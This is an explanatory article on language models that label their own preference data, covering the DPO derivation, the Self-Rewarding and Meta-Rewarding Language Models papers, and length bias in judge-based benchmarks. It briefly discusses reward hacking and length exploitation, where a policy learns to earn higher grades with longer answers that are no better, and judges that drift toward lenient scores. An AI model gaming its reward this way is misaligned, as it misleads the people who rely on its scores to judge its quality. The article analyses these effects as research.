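# Language models that label their own preference data

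## How a model can label its own preference data

Preference training comes late in the making of a chat model, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers to instructions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, a labeller marks one as better, and training makes answers like that one more likely and answers like the other less likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the labellers were at first people. In self-labelling, the model being trained writes the answers, ranks them itself and trains on the ranking, often for several rounds.

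The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Seed labels* are the preference labels that training starts with, which come from people or a stronger model.

### Why labels run short

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI project that is the template for RLHF. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a single prompt could yield many labels. The labels were noisy, though, since two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

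Human preference labels cost far more than labels from a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he has kept up to date, puts the 2026 price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a model label. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap seems to have grown from about elevenfold to a hundredfold or more.

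Human preference labels are also slow to collect. In Lambert's account, a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches. Buyers need to book mathematics and coding labellers weeks ahead.

Labels also go out of date as training changes the model, because older pairs compare answers it would no longer write. Practitioners commonly believe that preference data work best "on-policy", meaning that the labelled answers come from the current model or a close relative. Lambert concedes that the documentation for this is thin, and there is some evidence against it. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took chosen answers from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a tiny Qwen model, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than which model wrote the answers.

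The standard remedy is an *explicit reward model*, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Ouyang and colleagues trained one on their contractors' rankings, then used it to score the policy's answers to another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Such a model can score any number of answers, but its accuracy is limited. When they held out one group of contractors at a time, the reward models predicted the held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model relabelled two whole datasets after people had corrected it on only 6–7% of the annotations. Policies trained on the result beat policies trained on the full set of human labels, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

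A reward model extrapolates from a fixed set of comparisons and cannot learn anything new about what people want. Developers usually freeze it before they start training the policy against it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues for dropping the reward model because a frozen one cannot improve along with the policy it scores.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

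To see how a policy can do without the separate scorer, one has to follow the mathematics that links rewards to probabilities. It starts with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score r(x,y), and the chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

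Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ). A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

The policy then trains to earn a high score without straying too far from where it began:

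$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The *reference model* π_ref is an earlier copy of the policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of answer it trained on, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

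Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this objective can be met without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Write the KL term out as an average and merge it with the reward. For each prompt, maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - r(x,y)/\beta\big]$$

Now define a normalising constant, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which sums over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing by it turns π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) into a proper probability distribution, and the expression above becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

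$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model's distribution, tilt it toward high-reward answers, and rescale. A small β means a steep tilt. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum has a term for every text the model could write. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

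The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is therefore identical for both, and it drops out of the subtraction. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. Asking for the policy that makes the observed labels most probable gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), with y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one:

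$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_c - s_r)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)} \quad \text{for } i = c, r$$

The terms s_c and s_r are *implicit rewards*. Each is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of an answer and the reference model's probability of it. Training widens the gap between the two rewards, with the largest updates on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The probability of the chosen answer need not go up. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected answer more.

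Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewards which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, so DPO loses nothing when that amount cancels out. But the number that remains can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt, not to judge whether the policy answers one question better than another.

DPO also gives up a benefit of explicit reward models, which let developers keep scoring new answers to new prompts. Plain DPO trains only on a stored set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues noticed this limitation and ended their paper by asking whether a DPO-trained policy could label its own answers and so make use of unlabeled prompts.

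### Two ways to do without the separate model

One way a model can label its own preference data is by grading its answers. The policy gets a prompt containing the question, one of its own answers and marking instructions, and it writes a verdict. A language model in this role is called a *model judge*. Yuan and colleagues had their policy mark its answers out of five against a written rubric. Any model that follows instructions can attempt this, though not necessarily well. Lambert cites work that found model judges inconsistent from one reading to the next and biased towards their own writing. When the same policy wrote both answers being compared, the judge can't favour its own writing over another author's, but it may still favour whichever answer is more typical of the model.

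The alternative is to use the implicit reward as a score, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did with their DICE method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. The method computes the score from the probability of each answer under two models, without a marking prompt or a generated verdict. It requires a policy already trained with DPO, because the score measures how that training changed the probabilities. If the seed labels taught the policy to prefer long answers as well as careful ones, both qualities will raise the score.

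Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of pairs, but bias does not, because it skews labels in the same direction in every pair. When a policy trains on its own biased labels, nothing in the training loop corrects them.

Two similar methods each differ from this one in an essential way. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, but those choices train a separate reward model. In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning, 2024), the chosen answer is always written by a person and the rejected one by the model, so no judging is needed.

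### One pair, labelled both ways

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The policy writes answer A, which explains in 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that starch recrystallises faster in the cold. It also writes answer B, which makes the same point in 110 tokens and adds storage tips. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
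| Length in tokens | 30 | 110 |
| Three sampled grades out of 5 | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Mean grade | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −120 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −45 | −131 |
| Difference | 3 | 11 |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The written grades make A the chosen answer, but the implicit reward is 0.8 higher for B. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that difference into a 69% chance that B is preferred. Adding β log Z(x) to both rewards would not change the difference.

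The policy assigns A a far higher probability than B, but the implicit reward depends only on how much each probability has changed from the reference model. Both answers gained exactly 0.1 per token, so B wins because it has more tokens and the reward sums their gains. This can easily lead to *length exploitation*, where answers get longer because the labeller favours length, but their content does not improve. A judge that writes grades can also favour longer answers, but that would be a bias of the judge and not a result of summing over tokens.

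Neither calculation can determine which label is right. That requires an outside standard, such as human rankings of the same answers. The *label accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the self-made label agrees with that standard. DPO does not use the margin, so pairs with narrow and wide margins both enter training as a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

### The loop, round by round

Most schemes repeat the same cycle, however they produce the labels. The policy samples several answers to each of a few thousand prompts and scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy samples fresh answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues discarded pairs with equal scores because they show no preference.

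The reference model deserves some care here, because with implicit rewards it has two jobs. It is the baseline for scoring answers, and it is also the anchor in the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues use different models for the two. Call the model before any preference training π₋₁ and the model after DPO on the seed labels π₀:

| Round | Writes the answers | Implicit reward compares | Reference in DPO training | Result |
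|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π₀ | π₀ with π₋₁ | π₀ | π₁ |
| 2 | π₁ | π₁ with π₀ | π₁ | π₂ |
| 3 | π₂ | π₂ with π₁ | π₂ | π₃ |

In round 1, the score measures what the seed labels changed. From round 2 on, it measures what the previous round of self-labelling changed, so the outside preferences affect the score only indirectly. This can allow *drift*, the movement of the labeller's standard away from the one the seed labels set. The KL penalty's reference model also changes each round. The penalty ties π₃ to π₂, but nothing in the loss ties π₃ to π₀, so small changes over three steps can add up to a large one.

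At the start of a training round, the policy and its reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets the same weight. The only information kept from the scoring is which answer in each pair scored higher.

Written grades need no baseline, so scoring with them uses only the current policy. Yuan and colleagues likewise start each round from the model that the previous round produced.

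Models that label their own preference data usually still rely on outside information. It comes from the seed labels, the human-written answers used in earlier instruction training, and the prompts, which Yuan and colleagues generated mostly with a fixed second model, Llama 2-Chat. Chen and colleagues mix some of the original preference pairs back into every round, which partly addresses the worry about drift. Outside judgment can also help decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare it with the previous one on 253 validation prompts. Claude 2 supplied no labels, but its preferences helped select which policy was kept, so they count as outside judgment too.

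### How the gains get measured

Most of the reported gains are win rates on two public benchmarks, and in both of them a language model picks the winner.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The policy and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. More detailed answers can easily inflate the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

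The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much longer the answer is than GPT-4 Turbo's. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing gives the *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

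The correction is good but incomplete. Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% with the concise instruction and 30.3% with the verbose one. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a fuller answer can be a better one. Still, changing one line of the prompt moved the corrected score by twelve points, so a self-labelling gain of a few points should be interpreted with caution.

Arena-Hard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto) uses 500 harder, mostly technical prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. It first works out its own solution, then rates the pair on a five-point scale, once in each order because judges tend to favour a position. The benchmark separates models of similar strength well, but its basic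 score does not control for length. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. A style-controlled version, which adjusts for length, headers, bold type and lists, removed the advantage (41.7 without the request, 39.8 with it), so it matters which score a paper reports. Li and colleagues also found that the GPT-4 Turbo judge placed OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower.

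The main argument for trusting these benchmarks is their high correlation with human votes, but those correlations come from comparing a few dozen models built by different teams. Self-labelling studies use the benchmarks to compare successive rounds of one model, each trained toward what a language model prefers. If the labeller and the benchmark's judge favour the same qualities, the score can rise from round to round while a human reader notices no improvement, and a correlation computed across unrelated models would not reveal this. Dubois and colleagues make the same general point about length, which can predict human preference well enough until developers start optimising for the score.

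## Self-Rewarding Language Models and scoring by written rubric

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes the best-known scheme for grading in words. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University posted the paper in January 2024 and presented it at ICML that summer. In their conference slides, they gave a practical motive, which was that people find models' answers harder to judge as the answers get longer and more expert. Developers were already using GPT-4 to judge other models' answers, so the group trained one model both to answer and to grade, hoping it would get better at both.

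### Training one model for both jobs

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a base model trained only to predict text. Their human data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote answers to prompts and ranked them. They took 3,200 English prompts, each with its top-ranked answer, and trained the model to imitate those answers. They used the resulting model as the baseline for later comparisons.

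Teaching the model to grade was harder, because Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no scores out of five or written reasons for scores. The baseline model therefore generated both. It scored several human-written answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the results only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Many answers got a 4, so the researchers also discarded some of the examples with that score to make the set more balanced. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

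Training Llama 2 70B on the answers and the judging examples together produced M1. A first round of training on the model's own labels then produced M2, and a second produced M3.

### The rubric

The marking instructions build up a score one point at a time. An answer earns:

- one point for being relevant, even if it is incomplete;
- another for addressing a substantial part of the question;
- a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way;
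- a fourth for being clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, direct, comprehensive and well organised;
- a fifth for being expertly tailored to the question, with nothing extraneous.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the score. In one of the published judging examples, a volunteer answered the question "Who are you?" by saying they were an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The model went through the five criteria in turn and awarded only the point for relevance, for a score of 1 out of 5.

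None of the rubric's points depends on whether the answer is true, though the fifth requires expert knowledge. The model, acting as judge, was also instructed to use web search, which it could not do.

The judge's accuracy depends heavily on how the rubric is written. Yuan and colleagues first tried a rubric from earlier work that also used a five-point scale but described each score as a separate level of quality, so the judge had to choose one of five descriptions. With that rubric, the baseline model's grades agreed with the human ranking on only 26.6% of pairs, against 65.1% with the additive rubric. The rank correlation with the human order was −0.18, so the judge was ranking answers somewhat backwards. The group's explanation is that the model could not easily break the multiple-choice task into smaller judgments. The group needed human rankings to find out which rubric worked. It compared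 the two on the same test set that it later used to track the judge's progress, which may slightly overstate the winning rubric's accuracy.

### From grades to preference pairs

For each new prompt, the policy writes four answers and grades each one three times, because sampled grades vary. The average grades determine which two answers form the pair, and a prompt produces no pair if all four averages are equal. Ties are a particular weakness of written grades. The implicit reward that Chen and colleagues use almost never ties because it is a continuous number.

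M1 labelled 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts, and DPO on those pairs produced M2. M2 then labelled 6,942 pairs from about 15,000 prompts for training M3. The share of prompts that gave a usable pair fell from roughly 79% to 46%. Tied scores probably explain the drop, since Yuan and colleagues mention no other reason for discarding a pair. If so, M2's scores distinguished between its own answers less often than M1's did.

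The judging examples helped to prevent ties. When the group ran the same loop from the baseline model, without judge training, most grades were 4 and the model sometimes ignored the required format. Two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The resulting models still improved on the baseline but lagged far behind M2 and M3. The untrained judge supplied both worse labels and far fewer of them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

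The rejected answers also seem to matter. The researchers tried ordinary imitation training on 11,254 answers that the model had graded 5 out of 5, without any rejected answers. In a head-to-head comparison, the resulting model won 29% of the time and the baseline won 30%, so the extra data did not help.

### What improved

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings (pairs) | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
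| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not length-controlled | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

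The AlpacaEval win rate doubled over two rounds of self-labelling. M3 scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), which were all trained on much more proprietary data. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties, where the judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, rose less. GPT-4 judged all of these tests, so the results do not independently confirm one another.

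The gains shrink with each round. In the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added another round, which reached 22.97%. The successive gains were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the group expects them to stop eventually.

The rise in label accuracy was the more surprising result, because neither round of self-labelling included any new judging examples. The group guessed that grading is itself a task with instructions, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But most of the improvement came earlier, from training on the human-filtered judging examples, which added 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-labelling together added 3.0.

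The three-point gain in accuracy may also be close to noise. Test prompts had 2.85 ranked answers on average. If each of the 541 test examples is one graded answer, they cover about 190 prompts and perhaps 500 pairs, which gives an accuracy near 80% a standard error of almost two points. Other measures from the same test support a modest improvement. The rank correlation rose from 0.279 to 0.349, but the share of top-graded answers that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%.

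The test also measures how well the model ranks answers by different people, which can differ a lot in quality, whereas in training it ranks four of its own answers to the same prompt, which can be nearly identical. In one published pair, both answers to a request for smartphone photography tips list the same eight tips, in almost the same order and often in the same words. Only the chosen answer ends with a short summary. Nobody checked the labels on such pairs against human judgment, so the 81.7% figure may well overstate the accuracy of the labels that the policy trained on.

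### How much of the gain is length

M3's answers are 2.3 times as long as M1's. They are also longer than the GPT-4 Turbo answers they are compared against, which average 2,049 characters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the results, but they report only raw win rates. When Dubois and colleagues varied the level of detail they requested from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, its win rate ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% without any additional training. That range is wider than the whole gain from M1 to M3.

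Correcting for length also changes the comparison with better-known models. GPT-4's June 2023 version averaged 1,140 characters per answer and Claude 2 averaged 1,069, both less than half of M3's average. The correction raises their win rates to 30.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

M3 has no published length-controlled score, but it can be roughly estimated from models whose answers are of similar length. Two models on the leaderboard with answers averaging 2,521 and 2,616 characters lost 11% and 14% of their raw win rates after the length correction. A similar loss would put M3 at about 18%. M1's answers were about as long as those of Claude 2 and the June 2023 GPT-4, whose win rates the correction raised by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. If M1's rose as much, it would be between 16% and 19%, and M3's gain over M1 would almost disappear.

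The size of the correction varies between models, though. Guanaco 7B, a much weaker model with answers of 1,364 characters, scored 2.9% both before and after the correction. If M1's score also stayed the same, about eight of the original 10.5 points would remain. On these figures, length could explain between a quarter and all of the gain.

The experiment can't narrow that range, because length and everything else about the answers changed together in each round. Some of the added text may be what a reader would want, since the rubric gives a point for being comprehensive and withholds one for extraneous material, which ought to discourage padding. Separating the effect of length from that of the other changes would have required a second run with pairs matched for length, or at least a length-controlled comparison of M1 with M3. The paper also does not report the average lengths of the chosen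 and rejected answers, which would have shown whether the labels favoured longer answers.

Later evidence suggests that the method does more than lengthen answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran it on Llama 3 8B, correcting for length when choosing pairs, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.5%. Even that measure is still affected by length, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could move a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29%. The rerun's gain is about twice that range, but the rerun used a different model and a modified method, so it doesn't show how much length contributed to M3's results.

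### What did not improve

Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. On AlpacaEval, Yuan and colleagues found no improvement in that category, which has 52 of the 805 instructions. On MT-Bench, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 for M1 to 4.17 for M3, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. M3's reasoning score of 4.80 was still below the baseline's 5.30. The researchers suspect that the Open Assistant prompts contained too few reasoning tasks, and they conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of the knowledge it already has. The rubric probably doesn't help here, because it has no separate check for correctness and a wrong solution can still be relevant, well organised and thorough.

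Scores on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly. Between M1 and M3, ARC-Challenge fell by 4.4 points, GSM8K by 2.6 and Natural Questions by 3.6. M3 still beat the baseline on GSM8K but was behind it on the other two. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on these benchmarks as roughly maintained, which is fair for any one of them. But scores fell in both rounds on seven of the nine tests they ran, a pattern that is hard to attribute to chance. The largest drop was 5.8 points, on the easier version of ARC.

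The paper offers two explanations for the lower scores. First, the training prompts had little to do with these tests, and Ouyang and colleagues had seen similar losses in ordinary RLHF. Second, five of the nine tests are multiple-choice and scored by which option the model gives the highest probability, which is a different task from writing a good answer. The second explanation does not apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, which score the answer itself. The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the model's own labels were wrong, since training on human labels can also lower scores. But they do show that a model can get worse at other tasks while its win rate rises.

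### The human check

To see whether people agreed with GPT-4, the group picked 50 test prompts at random and compared the baseline's answer to each with those of M1, M2 and M3. Three raters judged every pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided. The later models beat the baseline by larger margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts.

The authors rated the answers themselves, and they knew what result they hoped for. Hiding the models' names protects against that bias only if raters can't identify the models from their answers, and an answer more than twice the usual length might reveal its source. Fifty prompts is a small sample, with a standard error of around seven points for a win rate near one half. People too are known to favour longer answers, as Dubois and colleagues point out. The check is some evidence that human readers can see the improvement, but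 it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

### The outside help

The name "self-rewarding" accurately describes the 10,906 preference pairs, since the policy wrote every answer and decided every label. But people wrote the 3,200 seed answers, human rankings were used to filter the judging examples and choose between the rubrics, and Claude 2 chose the checkpoints.

Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, working from eight examples at a time, and automatic filters removed near-duplicates. Its developers had trained it on more than a million human annotations, but it supplied no answers or labels, and the policy could probably have written the prompts itself. In a small trial, Yuan and colleagues asked M1, M2 and M3 to write prompts, and each model produced new ones in all 30 cases. M2 and M3 tended to go on to answer their own prompts, so their output would have needed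 some cleaning up.

The human rankings look much harder to replace. The researchers used them to filter the judging examples, and without those examples the judge gave nearly everything a 4. They also needed the rankings to discover that one rubric ranked answers backwards. The method depends heavily on these human judgments, although it needs few of them compared with ordinary RLHF.

### The limitations the authors give

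Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one model family at one size, with one seed dataset, and they don't know how the effect would change with more rounds or with stronger or weaker models. They say the growth in response length needs more study. They also leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their loop, in which the policy learns to write answers that earn high grades without being better. Language models produced both the training labels and most of the evaluation results, and Yuan and colleagues accept that this may need deeper analysis.

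"Self-Rewarding Language Models" includes no safety evaluation. The conference version notes that no safety criterion constrains the reward, and proposes using the same grading procedure to check answers for safety. In the best case, it suggests, a judge that improves each round could catch unsafe answers that earlier versions missed. The published rubric could not do this as written, because a thorough and well-organised answer to a harmful request could earn all five points.

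## Training the judge and refreshing the pairs when gains level off

The gains that Yuan and colleagues measured shrank with each round, and two later papers give different explanations. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Tianhao Wu and colleagues) attributes the slowdown to the judge, which gets little better at grading while the policy's answers improve. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the preference pairs, in which the model's best and worst answers to a prompt become too similar for DPO to learn much. Each group changed the training loop to remove the cause it suspected and reported higher win rates.

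### Grading the grades

The original loop trains the policy only on pairs of answers, so any improvement in its grading is a side effect. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original method, also trained the model on pairs of its own gradings, each with a written justification and a score. The same model writes the answers, grades them as the judge, and compares its gradings in a third role, the *meta-judge*.

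They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, and first trained it on the human-filtered judging examples from the earlier work. Each round used 5,000 prompts. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded every answer 11 times with the same five-point rubric.

For each prompt, the group trained the judge using the answer whose 11 grades varied the most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge received two gradings of that answer at a time, along with the question and the rubric, and picked the more accurate one. Eleven gradings make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compared each pair in both orders.

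The group also weighted the wins to correct for position bias. If the meta-judge picks the grading shown first 60% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. A grading that wins in both orders gets a full point. If the meta-judge picks whichever grading comes first both times, the two gradings tie at 0.4.

The group then used the weighted wins to fit Elo scores, which work like the hidden scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The gradings with the highest and lowest scores formed a preference pair, and the group used DPO to train the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers. The meta-judge also favoured wordy gradings, so the group discarded pairs in which the chosen grading was too long. It trained the judge this way only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in rounds three and four.

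### A length rule for choosing pairs

Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop picks the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answer is the shortest of those scoring close to the best, and the rejected answer is the longest of those scoring close to the worst. The answers in each group count as equal in quality. A parameter ρ sets how close a score must be, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

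In an invented example with ρ = 0.3, the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8, so the top band starts at 4.5 and the bottom band ends at 4.1.

| Answer | Mean score | Length in characters | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | top |
| B | 4.7 | 2,300 | top |
| C | 4.6 | 1,700 | top |
| D | 4.4 | 1,500 | – |
| E | 4.3 | 2,400 | – |
| F | 4.0 | 2,100 | bottom |
| G | 3.8 | 1,400 | bottom |

Choosing by score alone would pair A with G, and the chosen answer would be 1,200 characters longer than the rejected one. The length rule pairs C with F, so the chosen answer is 400 characters shorter. But the score gap also falls from 1.0 to 0.6, and the judge is more likely to have misranked a pair with close scores. DICE handles the same problem by subtracting a length penalty from each answer's score.

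The rule controls length well. In the last round of ordinary self-rewarding, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 cut the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%. Discarding pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters worked less well, with a length-controlled win rate of 32.9%.

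### How much the trained judge adds

The table compares the full method with ordinary self-rewarding. "Start" is the model after training on the judging examples, and all figures are percentages.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, with judge training | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate, without | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
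| Agreement with human rankings, with judge training | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement with human rankings, without | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, with judge training | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, without | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 22.9% before this training, so the full method gained 16.5 points. About 2.5 points came from the judging examples used before the first round, another 10 from ordinary self-rewarding, and the remaining 4, about a quarter of the total, from training the judge. Answer length doesn't explain those 4 points, since both final models' answers average about 2,000 characters.

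The 4-point difference is uncertain. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the full method finished at 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding at 27.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two runs also differed in more than the judge. Wu and colleagues describe the baseline as having the same length control, but it set the length-control parameter ρ to 0 for three rounds and 0.1 in the last, while the full method used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. In the second round, they kept the baseline model after one pass through the data and the full method's model after four.

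The timing is also odd. After three rounds the trained judge had an advantage of only 0.6 points, and almost all of the final difference appeared in round four, two rounds after judge training had stopped. A better judge could have a delayed effect, because its labels shape every later policy. But the advantage in win rate shrank in round three, even though the round-two model, which labelled that round's data, had the largest lead in agreement with GPT-4 of any round, at nearly seven points.

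### What happened to the judge

The judge agreed with human rankings slightly less at the end of training than at the start. On 580 human-ranked answers to 190 Open Assistant prompts, its agreement rose to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0%. Wu and colleagues suspect that training had made the model's own answers too different from the human-written ones in the test.

In a test closer to the judge's real work, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 was then asked whether it agreed. Agreement reached 64.5% for the judge trained on gradings and 64.4% for the judge without that training. Judge training clearly helped in the middle rounds, but the benefit had disappeared by the end.

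Meanwhile, the judge's scoring became more lenient. The group had it score the same answers after each round, and after two rounds the average had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The judge also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric specifies whole numbers. These fractional scores made it somewhat easier to tell good answers apart, but the high average left little room for better answers to score higher.

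The meta-judge's choices help to explain the shift. It preferred the higher-scoring of two gradings 63% of the time before any judge training and 98% of the time after one round, so in the second round the model was mostly learning to grade generously. Position bias also grew. When two gradings gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one shown first 48% of the time at the start and 88% after one round. Comparing the gradings in both orders stops this bias from favouring either one, but the verdicts then contain little information about which is better. Wu and colleagues say that position bias kept the judge from improving further in the third round.

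The underlying problem is that nothing trains the meta-judge, just as nothing in the original loop trained the judge. In their survey of such methods, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) conclude that meta-judging mostly checks judgments for consistency rather than truth, and that stacking models that share biases adds little.

Comparing answers directly, as Wu and colleagues suggest, might reduce the crowding of scores near the maximum. *GRRM* (2026) provides some support for this from machine translation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored translations one at a time, it gave the top mark to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the dataset. When it scored several candidates together, the range was 22% to 40%.

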